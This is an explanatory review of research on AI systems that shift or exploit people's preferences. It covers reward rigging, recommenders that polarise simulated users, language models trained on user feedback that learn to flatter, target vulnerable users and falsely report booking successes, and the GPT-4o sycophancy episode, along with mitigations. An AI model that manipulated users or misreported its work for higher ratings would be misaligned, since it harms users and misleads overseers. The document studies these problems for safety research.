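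A defender of the real-time reward might reply that the example with Bob uses the wrong numbers. If Bob dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist, −100 is too mild, and his penalty should grow with the number of steps at stake. Carroll and colleagues answer that the changed Bob could then raise his own scores to match, and neither version of Bob would have a reason to stop escalating.

### Letting the final self judge

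Another choice is to let the person at the end score everything that happened. A decent argument for this is that people often understand what they wanted better in hindsight. But it gives the system more incentive to influence them. Under the real-time reward, the system still received one bad score from Bob before his preferences changed. If only the final Bob scores, the system avoids that bad score because Bob's original preferences no longer count.

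| Number of steps | Do nothing | Always influence, scored by Bob at each step | Always influence, scored by the final Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 | 100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 | 200 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 | 300 |

Influence now pays even when the system looks only one step ahead.

Carroll and colleagues liken standard RLHF for language models to this objective. Annotators compare replies after reading them, when the replies may already have influenced their judgment. If a wrong answer sounds authoritative enough to convince an annotator, the annotator will score it as if it were correct. Training on such scores can likewise reward flattery and hiding information.

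The likeness is loose, partly because it depends on what counts as a step. Carroll and colleagues also list RLHF among the methods that resemble a purely short-sighted objective, since a whole reply can count as a single step. The person judging may also be a paid annotator reading somebody else's conversation. In that case, training rewards whatever sways annotators, and the effect on users depends on how much the same things sway users.

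### Steering the estimate instead of the person

Bob's system already knew how each version of him would score every action, so it had nothing to learn. A system that has to find out what people want can gain without changing anybody. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, study an agent that learns its reward function and pursues it at the same time. Their learning process is a rule that turns any complete history of actions and observations into probabilities for the possible reward functions R. The agent looks for the policy with the highest value:

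value = Σ P(history | policy) · Σ P(R | history) · R(history)

The history comes in twice. It is what the agent gets a score for, and it also determines which reward function gives the score.

The running example is a child who asks a parent for career advice. The same problem arises for an office assistant that has drafted a report and must find out whether the office wants a summary or a full analysis. The draft scores 10 as a summary and 1 as an analysis. The assistant can ask either Ana or Ben, and it treats the first answer as final. If it knows that Ana will say "summary" and Ben will say "analysis", it asks Ana, and so chooses the standard that gives its draft the higher score. Nobody's preferences have changed, and the assistant has learned nothing, since it already knew both answers.

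A learning process is riggable if the agent's policy can change the reward function it should expect to end up with, meaning the average of the possible reward functions weighted by their probabilities. It is unriggable if that average is the same under every policy, from any point in the history onwards. Being uninfluenceable is a stronger property. The probabilities of the reward functions must depend only on what the world is like, with the agent's observations serving as evidence about which world it is in:

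P(R | history) = Σ P(R | world) · P(world | history)

Whether the assistant's learning process has these properties depends on what it believes about its colleagues.

| What the assistant believes | Riggable | Influenceable |
|---|---|---|
| Ana will say "summary" and Ben will say "analysis" | Yes | Yes |
| Each answer is like a separate coin toss | No | Yes |
| Ana and Ben agree, but it doesn't know on what | No | No |

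With separate coin tosses, the assistant has an even chance of hearing "summary" whoever it asks, so it can't push the result toward the answer it prefers. But if Ana and Ben disagree, the result still depends on whom it asks, so no fact about the office determines what the office wants.

(Carroll and colleagues use "uninfluenceable" differently, for a person whose development no policy can alter. In the office example, Ana and Ben are uninfluenceable in that sense throughout.)

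Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because updating by Bayes' rule can't be expected to move beliefs in a known direction. In the first example with candidates A and B, one answer moves A's weight from 0.5 to 0.9 or 0.1 with equal probability, so the average stays at 0.5. This guarantee holds only if the candidates correctly describe how questions produce answers. Suppose the learner has a leading question that gets people to pick option 1 nine times in ten whatever they want, but it updates as if the answer were sincere. A's expected weight is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If option 1 is easier to provide, the learner gains by asking the leading question. If both candidates accounted for the effect of the question's wording, the answer would shift no weight.

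An unriggable process can still lead to very bad behavior. In another of Armstrong and colleagues' examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, it can press a switch that swaps the reward but not the side, so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins. Rewards for a white win and for a black win are still equally likely, so the process is unriggable. But the agent does best to press the switch, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

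Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. For any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one, defined over a richer set of possible worlds, that gives the same expected reward function after every history and so leads to the same best behaviour. However, this substitute can contain rewards that nobody holds. In one substitute for the coin-toss version of the office, if Ana and Ben would both answer "summary", the true reward is one and a half times the summary score minus half the analysis score. The theorem also covers the chess agent, which loses on purpose under either process.

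### Worse by every standard

The assistant did no harm by either standard when it chose to ask Ana instead of Ben, because the draft was equally good whoever it asked. Now suppose that asking Ana takes longer and loses the assistant 1 point, whichever kind of report the office wants.

| Whom it asks | Score as a summary | Score as an analysis | Standard it ends up with | Score it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
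| Ana | 9 | 0 | Summary | 9 |
| Ben | 10 | 1 | Analysis | 1 |

Asking Ben is better by both standards, but the assistant still asks Ana, because 9 is more than 1. It would do so as long as asking her lost fewer than 9 points. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty, meaning that the agent passes up a policy that would score higher under every reward function the learning process might settle on.

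They prove that an agent with an unriggable process never sacrifices reward with certainty if it follows the best policy for that process. An agent with a riggable process doesn't always do so either, as the version without the extra penalty shows. They also prove that a process is riggable if and only if its reward functions can be relabelled, by a transformation that preserves weighted averages, so that the best policy sacrifices reward with certainty. Subtracting 1 point for asking Ana is such a relabelling. So a designer who knows only that a process is riggable has to check the rewards themselves to rule the problem out.

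Changing the person can have the same effect. In the example of the generous marker, suppose there is one step and the person does the scoring after it. Influence then gets 20 from the changed person and doing nothing gets 5 from the original person, so the system chooses influence, even though each of them would score influence 5 points lower than doing nothing.

Armstrong and colleagues also trained agents in a small simulated grid. An agent received a reward of 10 for collecting money if its proper career was banking, and a reward of 1 for collecting a stethoscope if its proper career was medicine. It could find out which career was proper by walking to its mother or its father, and each move reduced its reward by 0.1.

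In one version, the agent knew that its mother would say banking and its father medicine. It learned to walk to its mother and back before taking the money, for a total of 9.5, although going straight to the money would have been 0.4 points better under both reward functions. In another version, both parents would have said medicine, and the agent learned to take the money without asking either of them. Without an answer, it gave each career an even chance and counted the money as worth half of 10, for a total of 4.9. Under the medicine reward, it got −0.1 when it could have had 0.9.

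These agents found the pathological policies in training, so such policies are more than a theoretical possibility. But the agents had only 36 states to learn, and Armstrong and colleagues had deliberately given them a faulty rule for learning from their parents. The results don't show how often a less artificial system would end up with such a rule.

The problem also arises only when a system acts while it is still learning. If developers collect all their comparisons first and then train a model on them, the model cannot influence which questions people answered. Assistants that keep a memory of a user and choose when to ask questions come closer to the case Armstrong and colleagues describe. They warn that a learning process which people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. But corrections during use are also the quickest way to keep up with a user's changing preferences.

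### From incentive to behaviour

The results about incentives describe the best policies under an objective. Several things have to be true before a real system behaves accordingly.

The system must be able to influence its users' preferences. Some systems have no action that would change what their users want, and some kinds of influence take more steps than the system's training covers.

Training must also find the gain from influencing preferences. If Bob's system shows him conspiracy theories once and then does nothing, it scores −100 from the original Bob and another −100 from the conspiracy theorist he has become. Doing nothing for both steps would have scored 20. A system that experiments with single steps of influence may therefore learn to avoid influence. It discovers the gain only if it keeps showing Bob conspiracy theories, or if it learns separately how the changed Bob scores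 things.

Changing someone's preferences also has to gain the learner more than it loses. If the changed Bob gave conspiracy theories 12 points a step instead of 100, the learner would gain by influencing him only over a horizon of at least 57 steps. If he gave them 10 or less, it would never gain. Carroll and colleagues describe a more concrete case, based on a cooking game in which a robot helps a human player make soup. Each soup takes three onions and one plate. The player gets a point of enjoyment for each delivery of the kind they like, and comes to like whatever they do most. A player who likes carrying plates can enjoy one delivery per soup, while one who likes onions can enjoy three. The robot could therefore gain by blocking the plates until the player gives up and starts on the onions. But a finished soup is worth 25 points, so if the pair makes one fewer soup because of the blocking,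 it takes about 13 more soups to make up the loss.

Even when all these conditions hold, an incentive to change people's preferences doesn't prove that a learner will do so. Carroll and colleagues cite chatbot flattery and clickbait as documented cases that fit their account, but simpler explanations fit them too. If annotators have always liked being agreed with, for example, training will produce an agreeable chatbot without changing anyone's preferences. Distinguishing between these explanations requires evidence about the people as well as the system.

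### Influence that people want

Influencing people's preferences can be valuable, though the examples so far have made it look like something to prevent. A good maths teacher changes what pupils enjoy and what they think worth doing, and that is much of the reason to have one. Carroll and colleagues say the same of educational assistants and therapy chatbots, whose main value may lie in their influence.

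A third example makes the difficulty precise. Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and an AI personal trainer can either nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While she is tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once she has exercised and feels energetic, she scores a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100. Bob's case has the same scores, states, actions and transitions. Many people would say the system should leave Bob alone but the trainer should nudge Diana. An objective that uses only the mathematical structure has to treat the two cases alike, so it gets at least one of them wrong.

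Not everyone will share both intuitions. Diana may have good reasons for wanting to be left in peace, and a trainer that overrides her is being paternalistic. The argument requires only that the right answer could differ between two cases with the same structure.

A stronger objection is that the model leaves out what makes the cases different. Bob might object to how the system changed him, for instance because it showed him falsehoods, while Diana might be glad that somebody pushed her. Carroll and colleagues accept that the result depends partly on this missing information. People in their model can score actions but can't directly score a change from one version of themselves to another, and Carroll and colleagues suggest adding such scores. They doubt, however, that anyone could elicit everything relevant in practice, particularly for a system that affects its users in many ways at once.

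Better measurement wouldn't remove the need for a choice either, because their model already assumes complete knowledge of how each version of a person would score every action and of what would turn one version into another. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), which builds on their framework, likewise concludes that once a model includes preference change, the target of alignment is undetermined until someone makes assumptions about which of the changing preferences should count.

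## Experiments on systems that shift preferences or exploit feedback

Experiments can test whether trained systems act on an incentive to influence people, but a rising score isn't enough to show it. Suppose users give a service's thrillers more thumbs-ups than they did a month ago. There are three possible reasons:

- Changed preferences: the users have come to want thrillers more, and would now choose them on other services too.
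- Changed answers: they want what they always wanted but rate differently, perhaps because they now believe that one thumbs-down removes every thriller from their page.
- Exploited approval: their wants and their way of rating are the same as before, but the service has found out what earns a thumbs-up, such as a famous face on the poster, whether or not they enjoy the film.

Testing newcomers helps distinguish exploited approval from changed preferences, because a system can exploit the approval of someone who has never used the service, but it can change a person's preferences only after some exposure. Correcting a false belief should reverse an answer that rested on it, but not a preference that has changed. Most of the experiments below use simulated users, whose preferences the researchers can look up.

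### When training finds the incentive

The training method can determine whether a system acts on an incentive, even when the score it is trained on stays the same. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) call an incentive hidden if the learner behaves as though it weren't there. They built two very small tests to find out which training methods keep it hidden.

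In one test, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, and its loss is the squared error. Predicting zero for both minimizes the expected loss in the current round. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will have no variance in the next round, which makes it perfectly predictable. Predicting just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the current expected loss and removes the first number's variance from the next one, so it lowers the total loss over time whenever that variance is above 0.25.

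The other test is a prisoner's dilemma in which the learner plays against its own previous move. Defecting always scores half a point more in the current round than cooperating, but cooperating in the previous round adds one point. Constant cooperation scores 0 a round and constant defection scores −0.5. Krueger and colleagues set the learner to maximise only the current reward, so it should defect.

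Learners almost always behaved as intended under ordinary training in both tests. Then Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, a method for tuning settings such as the size of each learning step. It trains many learners side by side and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. A learner that had given up some score early to get easier rounds later scored better by the end of an interval, so the method copied it. Many of the resulting learners cooperated, or predicted more than 0.5 for the second number. Larger populations and shorter intervals made this more common.

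Learners cooperated even when the interval between selection steps was a single round, which is too short for a learner to benefit from any sacrifice. Krueger and colleagues think this is because a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the last round too, so it collects the extra point and selection favours its current behaviour. They tested this explanation with Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method that estimates the value of each action, without a population and with no weight on future rewards. In three of five runs, the learner went on cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time. Giving future rewards no weight therefore doesn't guarantee that a learner will act only for immediate reward.

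Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service scored on how accurately it predicted clicks. Showing an article to one type of user increased those users' interest in its topic. It also made them more or less likely to return, depending on how much they liked the article. Over 20 trials, population-based training made the service more accurate, and users' interests changed faster and further. The audience typically shrank to a single type of user within a few hundred rounds, and sooner with population-based training.

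A more accurate service might shift its users more for unrelated reasons, so it is fairer to compare services of equal accuracy. Population-based training was associated with more shift than ordinary training above 60 per cent accuracy but less shift below it, so only fairly capable learners seem to have exploited the incentive.

In this environment, every article shown increases interest in its topic, so the simulated interests were certain to change. The experiment tests only how much the training method adds to that change. The shrinking audience is a separate effect. If every type of user but one has left, the average user's tastes have changed even though no individual's have, and a learner that pools its users' answers can't distinguish this from a change in individual tastes.

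### Recommenders that reshape simulated users

Population-based training was meant to tune the learner, and it introduced an incentive for influence only as a side effect. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning to maximise clicks over a whole session has that incentive built into its objective. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) define such a recommender as exploiting its influence on users if, in some situation, it recommends something different from what the same training would have taught it to recommend in a world where recommendations never affect preferences. This definition excludes a recommender that changes tastes by accident, because it would recommend the same things in both worlds.

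Their simulated recommender shows a user 30 articles, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Each of the five users starts with a probability of clicking on articles from each source. For the strongly left-wing user, these are 0.4 for left-wing articles and 0.1 for the other two kinds. Whenever a partisan user sees an article from the opposing side, they become more likely to click on their own side's articles, up to a maximum probability of 0.75.

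After training with Q-learning, the recommender showed articles to partisan users in three phases. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it identified which side they were on. In the second quarter, it mostly showed them articles from the opposing side, which they rarely clicked. In the second half, it showed them articles from their own side. Without polarisation, the middle phase would only have lost clicks, so the policy fits the definition. The recommender did not use these phases on the centrist user, because it had no way to change that user's tastes. It did use them on four kinds of user that were absent from training.

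Polarising users brought only a modest gain. A recommender that showed the strongly left-wing user only left-wing articles would get about 12 clicks. If polarisation raised the user's click probability to the maximum, the recommender would get perhaps 14 clicks, about 11 of them in the second half of the session. Kasirzadeh and Evans also tried a crude alternative that recommends at random for the first third of the session and then sticks with the most successful source. It earned a similar reward, and they find it worrying that training settled on polarising users for so little gain. But the random phase also shows each partisan user about three opposing articles, so this comparison doesn't show how well a recommender could do without polarising anybody.

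Kasirzadeh and Evans took the polarisation rule from studies in which seeing opposing views made social media users more partisan, but simplified it heavily. They chose a small, table-based form of Q-learning because it provably converges on the best policy. The result therefore shows that tampering is the best policy in this small world, but not whether the much larger neural networks in commercial recommenders would find an equivalent policy.

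In their 2022 study of recommenders, Carroll and colleagues simulated users whose tastes change less mechanically. At each step, the users move towards tastes they expect the service to satisfy, while still giving weight to what they like now. Users with certain tastes also choose less randomly, and a recommender can get more engagement from predictable users. The table shows total engagement over ten steps for a short-sighted recommender and for one trained by reinforcement learning to maximise that total.

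| Preferences used for scoring | Short-sighted recommender | Long-term recommender |
|---|---|---|
| The user's preferences at each step | 5.71 | 7.49 |
| The user's initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 |
| Preferences the user would have had under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 |

In a simulation by Carroll and colleagues, a long-term recommender did 31 per cent better than a short-sighted one on the usual measure, but its recommendations had no value when judged by the tastes its users started with. It had driven nearly all of them towards the same taste. The short-sighted recommender pulled users in the same direction, but less strongly. Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation so that a long-term recommender would act on the incentive to shift users' tastes, and they say that not all real settings will have this property.

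A real service couldn't fill in the last two rows of the table, because it records only clicks. Carroll and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to infer tastes from past recommendations and choices, and to predict how a new recommender would change them. The network estimated the long-term recommender's score under initial preferences at 1.28, but the true score was −0.08. It greatly underestimated the damage even though they had given it the correct rule for how tastes produce choices. It still ranked this recommender well below one that they had penalised for shifting tastes.

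### Language models that learn what earns a thumbs-up

Chatbot developers can collect free feedback from their users in the form of thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs. A model normally has no information about the paid annotator who will judge its reply, so it can learn only what works on annotators in general. When a user judges the reply, the conversation provides information about that user. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested how a language model uses that information.

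The experiments started with Llama 3 8B, a small model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. Training then made well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely, and the cycle repeated with the updated model. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few cycles in all four settings.

| Setting | What the model learned to do | Why its ratings rose |
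|---|---|---|
| Therapy-like conversations | Encourage harmful habits that users wanted to keep | Exploited approval |
| Booking a ticket when the booking tool fails | Report a success, or steer the user away from booking | Changed answers, because users believed something false |
| Advice on whether to try something harmful | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users went ahead | Changed answers, because users acted on the advice and enjoyed the result |
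| Political questions | Agree strongly with any view | Exploited approval |

None of these settings involves a lasting change of preference. Each conversation lasts one or two exchanges, the instructions that determine the ratings stay fixed, and no simulated user remembers an earlier conversation. The advice setting comes closest to changing the user, since the model affects what the user does and the user's experience then affects the rating. Williams and colleagues call that part of the set-up unrealistic, because the harmful choice is always enjoyable in the short term.

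It is also implausible that every user would reward encouragement of a harmful habit, so Williams and colleagues divided the users in the therapy setting into a group that did and a group that preferred sound advice. Even when the first group made up only 2 per cent of users, the model learned to recognise them from their background details and encouraged their habits, while advising the others appropriately. This policy scores highest because treating everyone alike would lose approval from one group or the other. The result held when the background details no longer described the first group as gullible.

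This makes the problem hard to detect. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, the trained models often scored about the same as the original, and when 2 per cent of users were exploitable, there was no difference. Asking a model to write out its reasoning before replying didn't reveal the cause either. The model almost always justified the harmful reply by appealing to the user's well-being, although its written reasoning may not reflect how it arrived at the reply.

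Two remedies had mixed results. Adding examples of safe behaviour to the training data did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up three quarters of the data, but it improved scores on the standard tests. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, it stopped the model from reporting false successes, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead.

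The theory in the previous section linked influence to long horizons, but here one or two exchanges were enough. Exploiting approval brings immediate reward, so the system doesn't need to change the person first. Williams and colleagues also tried horizons of up to ten steps. Training became unstable and the harm didn't increase much, so the experiment provides little evidence about slower kinds of influence.

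The same pattern appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters. All the models tested are small and date from 2024. A stronger model might be better at recognising exploitable users, or its safety training might hold up better, and these results don't show which would happen.

The experiment also had no human users. Williams and colleagues argue that the targeting result makes this less of a problem, because it requires only a few real people to rate replies in such ways. They also cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues that did use people. In that study, training on annotators' feedback led language models to mislead the annotators about factual and coding questions, and the annotators gave incorrect feedback as a result. The annotators presumably still wanted correct replies, so this is a case of changed answers rather than changed preferences.

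### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Something similar happened a few months later in ChatGPT, a widely used product. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

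OpenAI says user ratings were part of the cause. Its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* explains that the update relied too heavily on short-term feedback and didn't fully account for how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. The follow-up post, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, adds that the update introduced thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an additional reward signal, and that the changes weakened the primary one. Training on ratings may have taught the model to flatter, or the model may already have had a tendency to flatter that emerged once the primary signal, which had restrained it, lost influence. Both explanations may be right, and they can't be separated using a single release that changed several things at once.

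The update had also passed its tests. According to the article *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, some testers felt the model was slightly "off", but they had no explicit instructions to look for sycophancy. In A/B tests, which give different users different versions and compare the results, people rated the new version favourably, so the company released it.

The case looks most like exploited approval. The people in the A/B tests liked the new version, though it had presumably had little time to change what they wanted. The later complaints don't show that these people changed their minds, because other users may have made them. The complaints also don't rule out some effect on people's preferences. Ruling that out would require measuring the users as well as the model.

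OpenAI planned to respond by giving much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help against replies that please users at first and disappoint them later. But a longer horizon can also increase the reward for changing the person, as in Bob's case. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, the long-term recommender moved users furthest from their original tastes.

### Experiments on people

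Researchers can't observe real people's true preferences, so they have to use the design of the experiment to infer what has changed. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) changed people's answers by changing what those people believed about the system they were training.

Dandekar and colleagues propose that people who compare two pieces of behaviour also consider what the system is likely to do next. Suppose a car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. The cliff road is better for a flawless driver but much worse for a clumsy one, so someone who wants a fast and safe journey will prefer it only if they think the car drives well enough. Their model replaces the reward for each option in the Bradley-Terry formula with the advantage of taking it, assuming the system then behaves as the person expects.

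To test this, they asked people to help improve a simulated self-driving car by comparing 15 pairs of videos. Both videos in a pair showed legal driving, one faster and the other more cautious. Beforehand, one group watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched nothing. Of 259 participants, 146 passed the attention checks, and the analysis used 46 from each group.

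Participants who had seen the crashes preferred cautious driving more than those who had seen good driving did (p = 0.015). The effect was small. If we pick one person at random from each group, the chance that the one who saw crashes was more cautious is 31 percentage points higher than the chance that they were less cautious. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video.

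Dandekar and colleagues analyzed only answers in which participants said they were extremely confident. They did this to remove careless answers, but the videos could also have affected which answers people felt sure about. If so, the filter could have created or enlarged part of the difference. A replication that kept every answer would be more convincing.

If the effect is real, it is best described as a change in participants' answers rather than in their values. A short video of a car crashing is unlikely to alter how much someone values speed or safety, but it gives them good reason to expect a fast car to crash. Participants' written comments support this reading, since those who had seen the crashes described the car's skills less favourably.

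The distinction matters to a learner that tracks drift. If people watch the car while they train it, and the car improves, they will gradually become more willing to choose the faster video. A fixed-share learner would treat this as a change of preference and adapt to it. That may be the right response, because faster driving suits a better driver, but a model that represented the change as a new taste for speed could also favor fast driving by a worse driver. A system that controlled which demonstrations people saw could also steer their answers by hiding its failures, which Dandekar and colleagues warn against.

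They also used a simulation to measure how much a person's mistaken beliefs about an agent harm its training. The agent had to reach a goal on a small grid without falling off a cliff, and some of its moves were random. When half its moves were random, it scored −7.4 if the simulated person knew this, −8.5 if the person assumed a flawless agent and −10.9 if the person assumed one random move in ten. Accurate beliefs gave the best result at three of the four levels of randomness. The exception was one random move in ten, where the agent scored 3.1 if the person assumed it was flawless and 1.5 if the person knew the truth.

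Research on writing assistants provides evidence of a change in what people think, not just in how they answer. Wei and colleagues justify their model of co-evolving tastes partly by citing work in which people who had used a biased AI writing assistant held different opinions on the topic afterwards. An opinion that outlasts the writing task is closer to a changed preference than a thumbs-up is, but it is still not the same as the shift in tastes that their model assumes. The change in opinion would also have to last weeks or months to affect the data that trains the next model.

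None of these experiments covers the full loop with real people, in which a model changes what its users want, is retrained on their new answers, and then changes them further. In the GPT-4o update, users' ratings shaped a new model that was then released to users, but OpenAI explained only the change in the model, not any change in the users. The car study measured people's answers but didn't retrain the car on them. A study of the full loop could randomly assign people to a system that keeps learning from their ratings or to one that stays fixed. It would then have to measure what both groups want over several weeks, using questions that neither system helped choose.

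## Methods for limiting the learner's influence

When a system's score depends on preferences or answers that its actions can alter, it can raise that score by changing people. Researchers have proposed weakening this dependence at several points. Every proposal has a drawback, usually that the system becomes less useful or less able to adapt when people change for their own reasons.

### Freezing the target

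The simplest method is to learn someone's preferences once, before the system starts acting, and to score everything by them:

initial reward = Σ R_θ(0)(s_t, a_t, s_(t+1))

The scoring stays fixed even if the person later changes, so the system can't raise its score by making the person easier to please. If Bob starts out dreading conspiracy theories, the best policy is never to show him any.

Freezing the system stops it from following preference changes that it didn't cause. In the 200-round example, a learner frozen on candidate A would lose over three times as much as one using fixed-share. A frozen system also has to ignore later corrections, which helped assistants keep up with their users in Liang and colleagues' 2026 tests.

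Freezing the measured preferences can also keep people from changing, which Carroll and colleagues call lock-in in their 2024 work on changing reward functions. If Bob already believes in conspiracy theories when developers measure his preferences, the best policy always shows them to him, and would draw him back if he lost interest. In the cooking game, suppose the player cares only about carrying plates. Putting one onion in a pot would make them like onions somewhat, and they would then carry fewer plates. The robot therefore does better by keeping them away from the onions, even when an onion would help with the soup. Measuring preferences again later may not help, because by then Bob would ask for more conspiracy theories.

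A frozen target can also lead a system to change the person. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek has one great ambition, to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to, and his initial preferences favor that. Once he lives as a poet, he dislikes it and scores each step at −10, but those scores don't count, so the assistant keeps encouraging him indefinitely. The change in Derek, which the objective doesn't itself reward, is a side effect of giving him what he first wanted.

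In another of their examples, the system changes the person as a means to an end. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and would like to drink two, but he always drinks one less than he aims for. An assistant can get him to drink two by making him anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three. The original Charlie scores drinking two units at 0, the best possible score, but the anxious Charlie scores it at −5.

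### Changing the horizon

Since influence often increases reward only later, a developer might score the system over fewer steps. Carroll and colleagues identify three effects of doing so. A shorter horizon rules out some kinds of influence, because a system can't learn a ten-step manipulation in five-step training episodes. It also leaves less time to make up for the reward that influence loses at first, which took Bob's system three steps. But it can also hide harm that appears later.

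Their example of hidden harm is clickbait, which pleases users briefly and then makes them distrust the service. Suppose, for illustration, that a trusting user scores news at 5 and clickbait at 8, and that one piece of clickbait permanently lowers these scores to 2 and 1. A recommender that looks one step ahead shows clickbait, because 8 is more than 5. Over ten rounds, it can then earn at most 26 points, while showing only news earns 50. A recommender that plans all ten rounds shows news nine times and then clickbait in the last round, when the lost trust can't lower any later scores. If it instead makes a new ten-round plan before each round, it always shows news, because the current round is never the last one in the plan. Carroll and colleagues report that avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

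The effects can also combine so that influence has a higher total score than doing nothing only at intermediate horizons. In one of the constructed examples, roughly, the first two steps of influence score −10 each. The changed person then scores further influence at 9, 8, 7 and so on, dropping one point per step, while doing nothing always scores 1 per step. Influence has the higher total only at horizons of 6 to 15 steps. Extending the horizon from four steps to ten would therefore create the incentive to influence, and extending it again to twenty would remove it.

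To choose a safe horizon, a developer therefore has to know how soon each kind of influence raises the score and how soon its harms lower it. Some harms never lower the score. Bob the conspiracy theorist is content, so his earlier self's objections would not show up at any horizon. A short horizon also makes a system less capable, and Krueger and colleagues' experiments showed that a training method can reward long-term effects even when the stated objective is short-sighted.

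### Preferences as they would have been

A better target might be the preferences the person would have had without the system. This target would include changes from outside causes but exclude those the system caused. However, the designer has to estimate these preferences.

In their 2022 study of recommenders, Carroll and colleagues describe the ideal comparison as a user who could see and digest all the available content, with no service selecting a small part of it. No such user exists, so they use random recommendations instead. They estimate the effect of any recommender, including the random one, in three steps:

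1. They train a neural network on past recommendations and choices. From a user's history, it predicts the user's next tastes, and an assumed rule converts these into a probability for each choice. Training adjusts the network until it predicts the recorded choices well.
2. They simulate a new recommender. It offers items, the network supplies a choice, and that choice joins the history from which the network predicts the next one.
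3. They compare the resulting tastes with those under random recommendations and with the tastes the user began with.

The penalty is the gap between how much users value the items they pick under their current tastes and how much they would value them under the comparison tastes. If the designer subtracts a third of the gap for each of the two comparisons, the objective becomes a plain average:

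score = ⅓ · (value by current tastes) + ⅓ · (value by initial tastes) + ⅓ · (value by tastes under random recommendations)

In simulation, this reduced engagement from 7.49 to 5.28, slightly below the short-sighted recommender's level. But it raised value measured by users' initial tastes from −0.08 to 6.21, and value measured by their tastes under random recommendations from −1.09 to 4.57. These figures come from training directly on the simulated users. A recommender trained only on the network's predictions did nearly as well when tested on those users, scoring 5.48, 5.61 and 4.43 on the same three measures.

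A real service would have to train such a network on data from people its earlier recommenders had already influenced. Even the tastes it records as a user's initial ones may follow years of recommendations. The network must also predict responses to sequences of items that no earlier recommender showed. Carroll and colleagues hope that data from varied past recommenders will make this easier, and their own data came from a mixture of recommenders.

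Their results suggest that the estimates are least accurate when the recommender does the most damage. For the penalised recommender, the network estimated the value as judged by users' initial tastes at 5.57, fairly close to the true 6.21. It greatly underestimated the damage from the unpenalised one, perhaps because the training data held few histories in which users converged on a single taste. A service could collect better data by giving some users random recommendations, but this would make the service worse for them, and the data would show how preferences change on average more reliably than how any one person's change.

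The assumed rule linking users' tastes to their choices is another weak point. Carroll and colleagues found that the estimates were robust when they made the rule somewhat wrong, and that errors in predicting choices were a useful warning of the problem. But if users start rating differently while wanting the same things, a network with a fixed rule will infer that their tastes have changed.

Even with a perfect estimate of Derek's undisturbed preferences, an assistant scored by them would still push him into poetry, because he keeps his ambition when left alone. A stricter version in the 2024 paper allows only policies that leave the whole course of a person's preferences as it would have been without the system. In all five examples tabulated there, the best policy still allowed is inaction. Both versions also lose the benefits of good influence, such as a teacher's.

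### Removing the path through the person

A recommendation can raise a system's score because the user enjoys it, or because it changes the user so that later recommendations score better. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) train systems on an objective that counts only the first effect.

The designer first marks part of the world as "delicate", meaning that it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm through deliberate action, as someone's political beliefs might be. The designer then draws a diagram of causes and effects. The system has an incentive to control the delicate part only if a chain of causes runs from its action, through that part, to the reward. To break the chain, the designer scores each action as if the delicate part had developed the way it would have after some default action, while everything else responded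 to the action actually taken.

Their simplest example is an agent that has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route scores 1. The short route scores 10, but a person is blocking it, next to a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short route. The path-specific score is calculated as if the person kept blocking the short route whatever the agent does, so pushing gains nothing and the agent takes the long route. The agent can still respond to changes in the delicate part that it has no reason to cause, so if the person ends up in the river by accident, it takes the short route.

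To work out the default course, Farquhar and colleagues suggest that the designer simulate a trustworthy policy, use a rule for how the delicate part usually changes, or hold that part fixed. Holding it fixed amounts to freezing preferences, but only in the part marked as delicate.

Experiments alone can't measure the score over more than one step. Suppose a service recommends a thriller. The user's watch history now includes a thriller, which affects both what the service should recommend next and how much the user likes thrillers. The calculation needs the real history for the first effect and the default history for the second, and no user can have both. So the designer has to simulate the user or make further assumptions.

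Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on Krueger and colleagues' simulated news service. They treated the interests of users as delicate but let the service try to earn users' loyalty. All three defaults slowed the drift in interests with little loss of accuracy and added less than 15 per cent to training time. Interests still drifted, as they do in this simulation even when recommendations are random.

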